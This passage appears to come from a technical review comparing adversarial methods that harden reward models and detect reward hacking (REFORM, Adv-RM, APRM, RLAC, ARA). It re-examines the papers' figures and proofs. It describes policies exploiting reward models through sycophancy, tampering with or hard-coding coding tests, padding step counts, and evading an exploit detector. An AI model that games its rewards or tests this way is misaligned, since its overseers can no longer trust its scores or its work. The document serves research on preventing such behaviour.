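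Other examples are more encouraging. The ordinary model scored a factual answer about an illegal drug at −19.6 and sensible advice to a government regulator at −11.2, while the hardened model scored them at 6.1 and 9.0. The hardened model also raised the score of a guide to robbing a gas station, but only from −13.4 to −4.8. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each kind of change occurs. Applying the same four edits to rejected responses would be an easy way to find out.

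### Accuracy and the number of pairs

The hardened reward models lost little accuracy on unedited pairs.

| Dataset | Original pairs | With REFORM | With RRM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, REFORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

The test set has 512 pairs, so the losses amount to about three and nine pairs. An accuracy in this range has a standard error of about two percentage points, so both losses could be due to chance.

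Pathmanathan and Huang describe the addition as 5%, but REFORM added 4,253 and 7,390 pairs, a tenth of each original dataset. That is exactly two new pairs for every selected one, so the filter seems to have removed nothing, although many steered bad responses should have failed to fool the target. The team may have kept generating until each attempt succeeded, or may have skipped the filter. If they skipped it, the target already ranked some of the added pairs correctly, and part of the gain in robustness came from ordinary extra data.

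The reward model had to be retrained from scratch on the combined data. Fine-tuning the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty that kept its internal representations close to the original raised accuracy only to 52.32%. APO's reward model had a similar problem when it trained on golden pairs without human ones.

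### Do policies benefit?

Pathmanathan and Huang used the BeaverTails reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, to train a policy with PPO, and to label pairs of responses for DPO. With all three methods, the hardened reward model led to somewhat less harmful responses than the ordinary one, and readability stayed about the same. Diversity changed little. With PPO, the wording became slightly more varied and the meaning slightly less varied, while with DPO both became slightly less varied.

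The paper calls the harmfulness rating "utility", but a policy that refused every request would get the best rating. The results therefore don't show that the responses became more useful. Because the team stopped PPO early, the results also don't measure resistance to over-optimisation, which was Adv-RM's clearest benefit.

Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a policy won't pick up typos from a reward model that tolerates them, as long as the KL penalty keeps the policy near a starting policy that writes cleanly. In their view, readability depends mainly on the starting policy. Adv-RM takes nearly the opposite approach and trains the reward model to give lower scores to gibberish and missing punctuation. Pathmanathan and Huang's argument is reasonable for a short run with a strong penalty, but it relies on the penalty to prevent a fault that the reward model could have caught. One of the best-of-16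 responses in their paper contains stray characters and misspelled words, though the ordinary reward model might have picked it too.

### Prompted models that discover their own list

In 2026, several teams used language models to find weaknesses that nobody had listed. *BiasScope* (2026) does this for language models that act as judges. A teacher model edits responses to trigger known biases from a library. When the judge makes a mistake, it has to explain its verdict, and the teacher checks the explanation for signs of other biases. A new bias is added to the library only if a test confirms that it significantly affects the judge's decisions, and the next round starts from the larger library. Expanding the library this way removes the main limitation of a fixed list. However, a reward model that outputs only a score can't explain its mistakes, so BiasScope wouldn't work on one without changes.

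*RewardExplainer* (2026) has another language model write the explanations. This model examined 50 pairs of responses scored by a Mistral-based reward model and proposed six likely ways to earn undeserved reward, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The team built training data around these and fine-tuned three reward models, which did better on two benchmarks of reward hacking and judging bias. The reward models largely kept their general judging ability, so fine-tuning an existing reward model doesn't always cause the damage that Pathmanathan and Huang saw. The gains across several reward models also suggest that they share some of these weaknesses, unlike the faults that Adv-RM found.

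A prompted model can also look for faults in what the policy writes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* gets its penalties from a language model that periodically reads the policy's responses and describes bad behaviours the reward model seems to encourage. Without the penalties, such behaviours spread to most responses and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't explicitly score.

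A prompted attacker could also get more reliable labels than REFORM's by adding a definite error to a sound answer, as GPT-5-mini did for the legal questions in the HARVE benchmark. The attacker could then use the target's scores to revise the wording without changing the error, and a final check could confirm that the error was still there. This method would look for the target's weaknesses while basing the label on the response's content rather than on which model wrote it.

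## What changes when the attacker's errors can be checked?

In mathematics, a program can compare an attacker's work with a correct solution, so researchers don't have to infer that the work is bad from a second reward model's score or from who wrote it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses such a program in APRM, a method that trains an attacker and a reward model against each other. The paper reports that problem-solving language models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate with the APRM reward model than with the best competing one, but its table supports a gain of only about 2.3 points. The checking program also has gaps, and the trained reward model may have inherited one of them.

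### Scoring a solution step by step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, given the question and the earlier steps. *Rewarding Progress* contrasts this with an outcome reward model, which gives feedback only at the end and so provides less information about where a solution went wrong. But a process reward model needs labels for individual steps. People can't label every step at scale, and automatic labels had brought only limited gains.

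Automatic labeling often counts a step as correct if the solutions that contain it tend to reach the right final answer. Juneja and colleagues object that a wrong step can still lead to a right answer. For example, "canceling" the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4.

Policies can exploit step scores too. In experiments for *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model gave the whole response full marks. When the reward included the average score per step, the policy wrote more and more steps.

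### Four outcomes and their payoffs

Games between a deceptive writer and a checker predate APRM. In the prover–verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a sneaky prover writes convincing wrong solutions to fool a verifier. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to single steps. Their "sneaky generator" turns correct steps into wrong ones, a critic judges them, and the winner earns the reward.

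APRM's attacker, which Juneja and colleagues call the generator, also starts from a correct step. The steps come from MATH, a public dataset of competition problems with worked solutions. The attacker rewrites a step, a program checks whether the rewritten step is wrong, and the reward model judges it without access to the program's result.

| Attacker's step | Reward model's verdict | Attacker earns | Reward model earns | Sum |
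|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In APRM, both players lose when the reward model rejects a correct step. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the attacker would earn a point for that rejection and could succeed by writing correct steps that look odd. APRM's payoffs remove this incentive, but they also mean that the attacker never searches for good steps that the reward model underrates, which REFORM did.

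The payoffs limit how subtle the attacker's errors can be. Let $q$ be the risk that a rewritten step is still correct, and $p$ the chance that the reward model accepts it if it is wrong. The attacker's expected payoff is

$$(1-q)\,p - q$$

An obvious error that the reward model always catches earns 0, so a subtle one is worth trying only if $q < p/(1+p)$, where $q is the risk that the attempt leaves the step correct and $p$ is the chance that the reward model accepts a subtle error. If the reward model accepts half of such errors, $q$ must be below 33%. If it improves and accepts only a tenth, $q$ must be below 9%. An error must therefore be hard for the reward model to notice but easy for the checking program to confirm.

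### How the checker decides

The lay summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* for the 2026 ICML conference describes the checker as a fast set of automatic mathematical checks that replaces a person or a large AI judge. The first public version, from November 2025, gives the details. The checker first makes sure that the new step is a plausible variant of the original:

- its length is between half and twice the original's;
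- it isn't identical to the original, and turning one into the other changes at most 35% of the text;
- a small language model rates the similarity of the two between 0.5 and 0.9.

It then looks for errors. Where it can extract formulas, it tests whether they are equivalent and whether they give the same values when numbers replace the variables. It also checks for inconsistent units, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and illegal operations such as division by zero. Finally, it compares the numbers, names and operators in the two steps and checks that each variable still has the same meaning.

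As printed, the rule for combining these tests appears to count a step as wrong only if it meets all seven conditions, including a misapplied theorem and inconsistent units, so almost no real mistake would qualify. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker miscounts the odd numbers on a die, which involves neither theorems nor units. The experiments presumably used a looser rule, perhaps one that counts a step as wrong if it meets any one of the conditions.

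A looser rule can mark correct steps as wrong. Suppose a problem asks for two positive numbers that differ by 2 and have a product of 48. The reference step is "Let $x$ be the smaller number, so $x(x+2) = 48$," and the attacker writes "Let $x$ be the larger number, so $x(x-2) = 48$." Both steps are correct and lead to 6 and 8. But the left-hand sides differ by $4x$ (at $x = 1$ they equal 3 and −1), and $x$ has a different meaning, so several tests would mark the attacker's step as wrong. If the rest of the wording changed enough to meet the similarity limit, the attacker would gain a point and the reward model would lose one, even though the reward model was right to accept the step.

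Juneja and colleagues also don't explain what happens to a step that fails the first group of tests. The checker has only two labels. If such a step counts as correct, the attacker loses a point, which discourages it from writing nonsense, but the reward model earns a point for accepting the nonsense. Leaving the step out of the reward model's training would avoid this.

One of the paper's examples doesn't fit its description of the checker. The example asks for the probability of a 2 on the second roll of a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. Late in training, the attacker correctly calculates probabilities of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, then takes their plain average, 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the correct answer is 2/9. This is a good deceptive error because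 only the weighting is wrong. But the attacker's step is about 170 characters longer than the correct step printed with it, so at least 44% of it must be new, and the limit is 35%. Either the experiments used a looser limit, or this step would not have counted as a success.

### An error that leaves the formulas unchanged

The reward model often fails to notice when a solver applies a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the attacker is too weak to produce such errors, but the way the attacker is scored suggests another explanation. If a solver uses a theorem where it doesn't apply, the formulas may look exactly as they would in a valid proof. The checker is supposed to test theorem conditions, but its description doesn't explain how a program without a language model would do this for ordinary mathematical prose. If the checker misses the error, the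 step counts as correct and the attacker loses a point, so training would steer the attacker away from the errors that the reward model misses.

Even the human comments on these cases contain a mistake. In one, the solver uses a test for alternating series to conclude that

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n}$$

converges. Juneja and colleagues rightly object that the signs don't alternate from term to term, but they add that the series converges conditionally. It actually diverges. The terms with $\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor = k$ all have the same sign and add up to about 2, however large $k$ is, so the running total never settles.

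Another example is supposed to show the reward model catching a wrong step that leads to a right answer. The solver evaluates $(x^5-1)/(x-1)$ at $x = 1$ by cancelling $x-1$, and gets 5. If the question is about the value at that point, the expression is undefined and 5 is wrong. If it is about the limit, the cancellation is valid and the reward model flagged a correct step as wrong. Errors are easier to check in mathematics than in open-ended writing, but the meaning of the question can still be unclear.

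Checking the final answer is simpler and usually more reliable. The attacker in *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) writes a whole answer with hidden errors and earns its main reward when the final answer doesn't match the reference. A mismatch shows that something went wrong but not where, so it can't directly label a step.

### Taking turns

The attacker and the reward model are both built on Llama-3.1-8B. One takes five training steps while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps from the worked solutions. The rest are wrong steps from the current attacker and from earlier versions, which are included so that the reward model doesn't forget old errors. Ma and colleagues' pool of recent comparisons serves the same purpose.

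As with Adv-RM's pairs, the reward model could learn to recognise the attacker's style, but the risk is probably smaller here because each wrong step is a close variant of a correct one.

Ordinary training can make two competing models circle each other. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but if both follow their gradients with a learning rate of $\eta$, each update multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, and they spiral outwards. APRM uses optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), which corrects each update with the previous gradient:

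$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for both players' parameters and $F$ for their combined gradients. In the example, the players now move inwards if $\eta$ is small enough.

### What the equilibrium theorems assume

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has at least one Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes a length limit, which makes the number of possible steps finite, and players that can assign any probabilities to those steps. A neural network may not be able to represent the equilibrium probabilities, and training may not find them. The paper acknowledges both points in a footnote and does not claim to reach an equilibrium.

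A second theorem states that OGDA converges quickly to a unique equilibrium. To get this result, the payoffs include a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output, which make each player's payoff strongly concave (curved downwards) in its own strategy. The argument then assumes that this makes the whole game well behaved, which is not true in general. Suppose two players choose $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1 and receive

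$$u_1 = xy - 0.005x^2, \qquad u_2 = xy - 0.005y^2$$

Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own choice, yet $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are all equilibria. The argument works in a zero-sum game because the interaction terms cancel. APRM isn't zero-sum, and its proof doesn't include the additional step needed to show that the interaction between the players creates no extra equilibria.

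The paper also claims that the penalty and the bonus stop the attacker from repeating one trick, but they guarantee only that every possible step keeps some probability. With both coefficients at 0.01, as in the experiments, a one-point advantage in expected payoff multiplies a step's probability by $e^{50}$ at the theoretical optimum. An attacker could therefore write one kind of error almost every time and still satisfy the theorem, which gives little assurance of the variety that Adv-RM's attacks seemed to lack.

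### Recomputing the gains

In the main experiments, the trained reward model guided four solvers, with up to five attempts at each step. Of the five benchmarks, only MATH500 comes from the same source as the training data. The strongest competitor was ReST-MCTS, which uses a tree search to generate training data for a process reward model. The table shows APRM's accuracy minus ReST-MCTS's in percentage points, with unweighted averages of the printed scores.

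| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Average | −0.9 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.3 |

All of the average gain comes from benchmarks outside the training distribution. Juneja and colleagues report that the largest gain, 5.3 points, was on JEEBench, but according to the scores, the gain was 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. They probably named the wrong benchmark, since they attribute the largest gain to OlympiadBench in a draft passage in their appendix.

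Several of the paper's averages also don't match the scores in their rows. The worst case is ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, whose five scores average 79.9, while the printed average is 72.6. Most of the other averages appear to weight each benchmark by its number of questions. Judging from the percentages, the benchmarks had about 250, 250, 236, 83 and 30 questions. With those weights, the ReST-MCTS average would be 82.6, so the first digit of the printed figure may be a typo.

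The paper cites the incorrect average, which puts ReST-MCTS 7.6 points below prompting methods with Gemma-3-27B, as a sign that reward models trained on fixed data stop helping stronger solvers. The corrected average puts ReST-MCTS more than two points above those methods. APRM's overall gain is also about 2.4 points when weighted by number of questions, so neither method of averaging gives 3.4.

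A gain of that size is roughly 20 more correct answers out of about 850. The pattern is similar for all four solvers, but they answered the same questions and used the same trained reward model, so they aren't four independent tests. The paper reports no standard errors or repeated training runs.

### Does the adaptive attacker matter?

The comparison with a baseline labeled "Hard Neg.", presumably a reward model trained on a fixed set of difficult wrong steps, is the best test of whether an attacker that keeps adapting is useful. APRM's plain average was 3.3 points higher than the baseline's with GPT-OSS-120B and 5.6 points higher with Gemma-3-27B. This suggests that the adaptation helps, although the paper doesn't describe how the fixed set was made.

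Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to single steps, using two process reward models that differed only in their random seed. APRM outperformed this version by 7.2 and 22 points with the same two solvers. A model that differs only in its seed is a poor second reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how Adv-RM would do with a better one. APRM also had a correct reference for every step, which Adv-RM doesn't need.

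The training method mattered about as much as the attacker. With GPT-OSS-20B, APRM averaged 84.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.3% for ReST-MCTS, an existing method. APRM's average fell to 80.4% without the bonus for varied output and to 78.7% without OGDA, so an adversarial game with a standard optimiser would have done worse than ReST-MCTS. APRM needed little extra computing, at 72 GPU-hours compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

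Agreement with human judgments tests the labels more directly. On a subset of PRM800K, a public dataset of human-labelled steps, APRM was the most accurate of the methods compared. The checker's mistakes evidently didn't stop the reward model from learning much of what people recognise as an error.

The evidence for transfer to other sciences is weaker. On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points. With Gemma-3-12B as the solver, a prompting method called Tree of Thoughts scored 47.6%, well above APRM's 43.2%. APRM's scores with this solver were also 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS's, in relative terms, in each of the ten subjects. Chance should make that gap vary much more between subjects, and the paper doesn't explain why it doesn't.

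### Training a policy on the step scores

Juneja and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning, using the process reward model together with a reward for a correct final answer. Of the APRM experiments, this one is the most similar to the RLHF tests of other schemes.

| Reward for training | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
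| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| ReST-MCTS and final answer | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| APRM and final answer | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

The gains are larger than with a guided solver, and they extend to MATH500. Correct final answers are much harder to fake than a high reward model score, so the improvement is probably real.

However, the reward is the sum of the reward model's probabilities for all steps. Ten steps rated 0.8 earn 8 points, while five steps rated 0.95 earn only 4.75, so a policy can increase its reward by padding its solution. *Stop Summation* identifies this kind of sum as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models, and proposes using the lowest step score instead, which would make the shorter solution score higher. Juneja and colleagues don't report how the number of steps changed or how the policy behaved in longer training. Their results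 therefore show that the reward model gives a useful signal, but not whether adversarial training delays over-optimisation, as it did for Adv-RM.

### RLAC attacks the response instead

Some responses have no reference solution but contain claims that a program can check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to name one likely failure in a policy's response, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator then tests whether the failure is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

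The scheme relies on a simple equivalence. A response meets every requirement $c$ exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so

$$\min_{c}\, R(x,y,c)$$

is 1 for a fully correct response and 0 for any other, where $R$ is the validator's verdict. A perfect critic would find the failing requirement at once, and the validator wouldn't have to test the rest. A weak critic would miss failures and let a bad response earn full reward, which is why the critic has to keep learning.

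When 8-billion-parameter policies wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts stated by the RLAC policy were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checks every fact and 72.3% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. RLAC made about 77,000 calls to the validator, while the exhaustive method made 439,000. The same fact-checking system served as both validator and final test, so any errors it makes would also affect the evaluation.

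RLAC reverses the direction of APRM's attack by having a critic look for faults in the policy's response. The validator's verdict replaces a reward model's score, so RLAC produces a better policy but not a hardened reward model that developers can reuse without the validator.

### What doesn't carry over to open-ended responses

A worked solution is a useful reference because a step that differs slightly from it is usually either definitely right or definitely wrong. But two good replies to a request for advice may have almost nothing in common. A checker that measured distance from a reference reply would reject most good alternatives, just as it would reject a correct step that gives $x$ a different meaning. It might also accept a bad reply that kept the reference's wording but left out an essential warning.

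APRM's attacker also stays close to a correct step. This makes the labels more reliable, but it rules out many of the faults that Adv-RM found, such as repeating the prompt or filling the middle of an answer with gibberish. Those responses would fail the similarity and length tests even though they are obviously bad.

The easiest rule to transfer is that the attacker loses a point unless an outside check confirms the error. For a biography, an attacker could change a date, a validator could confirm that the new date is wrong, and the reward model could learn to prefer the original. Tests could similarly confirm errors in code. This would give reliable labels for factual and programming errors in responses that are otherwise open-ended. No comparable validator exists for whether advice is wise or an explanation suits its reader, so people, a language model judge or a second reward model would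 still need to confirm the attacker's successes in those cases.

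## Is it better to retrain the reward model or to train a detector?

Developers can retrain the reward model on an attacker's responses, as Adv-RM does, which changes its scores once. Or they can leave the reward model as it is and train a detector on them, which checks each response during RLHF and lowers the reward of any that look like exploits. In the only direct comparison so far, a detector reduced flattery and cheating on coding tests more than retraining on the same attacker's responses did. But the team that designed the detector ran that comparison, and in a later experiment by other researchers, policies often got past detectors that had looked accurate before training.

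### The case for each

A retrained reward model can replace the old one wherever developers use it, including reinforcement learning, best-of-$n$ sampling and labeling pairs for DPO, without a separate detector. The main risk is that the new training pairs, particularly mislabeled ones, also change the scores of ordinary responses.

A detector leaves the reward model unchanged, so developers can adjust the detector's strength or switch it off without retraining. It also has a narrower task than the reward model. An accurate answer and a flattering one may both score 3, but the reward model may have reached those scores in different ways. A detector that reads the reward model's activations could distinguish the two answers.

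Retraining the reward model and training a detector are similar approaches. If neither the reward model nor the detector changes during RLHF, their combined output is a fixed reward function, which a policy can over-optimise like any other. The main difference is that a reward model learns which of two responses is better, while a detector learns whether a single response is an exploit.

### How ARA trains its Hacker and Auditor

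Beigi, Jin and colleagues introduced Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a two-stage method, in their February 2026 paper *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. In the first stage, an attacker called the Hacker and a detector called the Auditor train against each other while the reward model stays frozen.

The Auditor is a small network with 25 to 50 million parameters. It reads $h_{x,y}$, the 4,096 numbers in the reward model's last layer before the score, and outputs $A$, the estimated probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker begins as a copy of the starting policy and uses PPO to maximise

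$$R_\theta(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(h_{x,y})$$

minus a KL penalty. With $\lambda_A = 0.5$, raising an exploit's Auditor score from 0.21 to 0.89 earns the Hacker 0.72 points.

Adv-RM's attacker earns most of its reward from a low second score, but the Hacker gains nothing by writing badly. The Hacker trains like an ordinary policy with an added reward for avoiding detection, so it should find the kinds of exploit that RLHF itself would find and miss oddities such as unpunctuated text.

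Beigi and colleagues try to keep the Hacker and the Auditor evenly matched. During a 200-step warm-up, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, it trains only while its average score for the Hacker's recent responses is above 0.5, a sign that the Hacker is getting past it. A buffer of 1,000 older exploits that the Auditor still misses keeps it from forgetting them. Without the warm-up, the final policy cheated on 25.5% of coding tasks instead of 18.4%, and cutting the buffer to 250 exploits had almost the same effect.

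### Which of the Hacker's responses are exploits?

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses will be good, so the Auditor can't treat them all as exploits. ARA selects the suspects with two measurements, both of which use the chosen and rejected responses that the preference data contains for the same prompt. The first is how far the Hacker's response outscores the chosen one, relative to the gap between chosen and rejected. With $r_h$, $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the reward model's scores of the Hacker's, the chosen and the rejected response, it is

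$$G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r_h - r_w}{|r_w - r_l|}\right)$$

The second is a direction. In the space of activations, one arrow runs from the rejected response to the chosen one and another from the rejected response to the Hacker's. $C$ is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The suspicion score is

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

(Both formulas omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the chosen one 2 and the Hacker's 3.5, so $G$ is 1.5. If $C$ is 0.8, the suspicion score is 0.3, and the Hacker's response looks like a stronger version of what people preferred. If $C$ is 0.1, the suspicion score is 1.35, and the response seems to score highly for some other reason.

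However, a response can be better in some other way and deserve its reward. Suppose both responses in the preference data give the wrong date for a battle and people chose the more polite one. A Hacker response with the right date might outscore both and move in a different direction from politeness, and ARA would mark it as an exploit. The selection also puts a lot of weight on close pairs. If the chosen and rejected responses differ by only 0.1 points, a Hacker response that scores 0.5 points above the chosen one gets a $G$ of 5.

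The opposite mistake is to miss an exploit that follows the preference direction. If people chose the longer response, and the Hacker writes one that is longer still, the two directions may match and $S$ will be low. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that ARA alone may not be enough to handle such failures or faults in the preference data. To handle a bias towards length, the method therefore depends on pairs in which people didn't choose the longer response.

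The selection still helps. The team measured detection by AUC, the chance that the Auditor scores a random genuine response higher than a random exploit (0.5 for guessing). The AUC was 0.82 with the full method and 0.74 when the Auditor trained on the Hacker's responses without this selection. It fell to 0.76 without an extra loss term that groups genuine responses together and exploits together, so that term was about as important.

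### The gate, worked through

In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen and an ordinary policy trains with PPO on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R_\theta(x,y)\cdot A(h_{x,y})^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severely the gate treats suspect responses. Beigi and colleagues use 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. The Auditor's average scores were 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. At $\gamma = 2$, a genuine response with the average score keeps $0.89^2$, or 79%, of its reward, and an exploit keeps $0.21^2$, or 4.4%.

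The table applies the gate to two invented responses, first with one set of rewards and then with 4 subtracted from each.

| Response | Share kept | Reward | Gated reward | Reward minus 4 | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 79% | 2 | 1.58 | −2 | −1.58 |
| Exploit | 4.4% | 3 | 0.13 | −1 | −0.04 |

When rewards are positive, the gate puts the genuine response ahead of the exploit, so training favors the genuine response. When rewards are negative, the gate instead widens the exploit's lead from one point to 1.54, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number brings it closer to zero.

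This matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so its raw scores can easily be negative. The scores in one of the team's tests lie between 0 and 1, which suggests they rescaled the rewards. A developer who applied the formula to raw scores could end up encouraging exploits.

Even when rewards are positive, scaling down the reward for a caught exploit leaves it near zero, so the policy's incentive depends on what an honest failure receives. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this with GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. If passing a test gives a reward of 1 and failing gives 0, setting a caught exploit's reward to 0 only makes it as good as failing. The recipe that worked set it to −1, which put it below an honest failure. The experiments used small models and ran for only 40 steps after exploits had appeared, but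 they suggest that subtracting a penalty may work better than scaling the reward down.

The averages of 0.89 and 0.21 may also make the gate look more reliable than it is. If the Auditor scored every response either 0 or 1, those averages would imply an AUC of 0.84. Less extreme scores with the same averages would normally give a higher AUC, but the reported AUC is 0.82. Either the averages and the AUC come from different test sets, or the Auditor often gives wrong scores that are close to 0 or 1. In the latter case, about one exploit in five could keep nearly all of its reward, and training would make those exploits more common.

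### Retraining and gating compared

The revised paper adds the two comparisons most relevant to this question. One is with Adv-RM, and the other is with RM-FT, which fine-tunes the reward model on the Hacker's responses and then runs ordinary RLHF. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
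| PPO, original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. GPT-4 classified responses as code gaming if they wrote the expected test outputs into the program or tampered with the tests. The last column uses tests that were never shown to the policy.

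Comparing Adv-RM with PPO shows the benefit of retraining on any adversarial responses, which lowered both exploit rates by about 20 percentage points. RM-FT also retrains the reward model but uses a different attacker, and it lowered the rates by another 4.5 and 4.1 points. ARA keeps RM-FT's attacker but replaces retraining with the gate, which lowered sycophancy by another 6.7 points and code gaming by another 13.9.

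ARA also kept nearly all of PPO's helpfulness, while retraining on the Hacker's responses lowered it by 8.8 points. Sycophancy returned close to its level before RLHF, but code gaming, at 18.4%, was still almost five times the starting policy's rate. The three methods ranked in the same order on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They also ranked in that order on response length, with Llama-3.1-8B averaging 198 tokens with Adv-RM, 184 with RM-FT and 157 with ARA.

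The last step does not compare gating and retraining on equal terms, though. The Auditor kept improving against a Hacker trained to evade it, whereas the reward model in RM-FT was trained only on the finished data, with no new attacks. Adv-RM's reward models did best after two rounds of attack and retraining. A fairer test would use the Hacker to attack the retrained reward model, then retrain the reward model again.

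How the team retrained the reward model may matter too. Pathmanathan and Huang's BeaverTails reward model became almost useless after fine-tuning on new pairs alone, and the drop in helpfulness with RM-FT could be a milder form of the same damage. Mislabelled pairs could also explain the drop. With ARA's standard settings, the Hacker had a verified exploit yield of 71%, which presumably means nearly three in ten of the responses checked were not exploits.

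### Do shared biases explain Adv-RM's higher rates?

Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM does worse because its two reward models learned the same biases from the same training data. Both overrate flattery, so Adv-RM's attacker is not rewarded for writing it. Flattery and code gaming are in-distribution exploits, which resemble responses in the preference data, but Bukharin and colleagues designed Adv-RM to find out-of-distribution ones. The argument is plausible because reward models often share errors.

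The comparison doesn't test this explanation directly, however, because exploit rates after RLHF don't show whether the two reward models agreed about the exploits. The results also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, most of ARA's advantage would come from its better attacker. But replacing Adv-RM's attacker with the Hacker accounts for only 4.5 of the 11.2 points by which ARA beats Adv-RM on sycophancy, and 4.1 of the 18.0 points on code gaming. The rest appears only when the gate replaces retraining.

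Adv-RM also worked better than the explanation implies. It removed 20 of the 33.5 points of sycophancy that PPO had added. Averaging the scores of several reward models removed 17.8, though averaging should not reduce a bias that every model shares equally. Part of each reduction may have come from the policy changing less during training, since helpfulness also fell. A stronger KL penalty, which limits how much the policy changes, removed 13.8 points on its own.

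The ARA team ran Adv-RM themselves, apparently without its designers' involvement. They set $\gamma$ and the Auditor's size separately for each kind of exploit, and it's unclear whether they tuned Adv-RM as carefully. The tests also favour ARA, because they cover the exploits it was trained to detect and none of the gibberish or repeated prompts that Adv-RM finds. To test whether shared preference data is the problem, one could give Adv-RM a second reward model trained on different data. If it is, Adv-RM's exploit rates should drop.

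### A detector trained on one exploit may miss another

In real training, developers won't know in advance which exploit a policy will find. The first version of the ARA paper used experiments with Llama-2-7B to test how well an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit detects the others.

| Auditor trained on | AUC for sycophancy | AUC for length | AUC for code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
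| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

Detectors for sycophancy and length exploits are nearly interchangeable. This fits the finding that the two exploits produce similar activations in the reward model. A detector for either one does only a little better than guessing when used on code gaming, or the reverse.

Even so, gating with the sycophancy Auditor lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. Beigi and colleagues count this as a weaker but meaningful transfer. A simpler explanation is that the gate reduces rewards in general, so the policy changes less. A KL penalty lowered code gaming to 48.5% without a detector. The transfer between sycophancy and length is more convincing, because the length Auditor lowered sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, while the KL penalty lowered it only to 58.3%.

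Exploits seem to generalise more easily than the ability to detect them. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, but an Auditor trained on code gaming had an AUC of just 0.62 for sycophancy. Training an Auditor on all three kinds of exploit brought its results close to those of the specialised Auditors, but this doesn't help with kinds left out of the training.

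### Can a policy get past a frozen detector?

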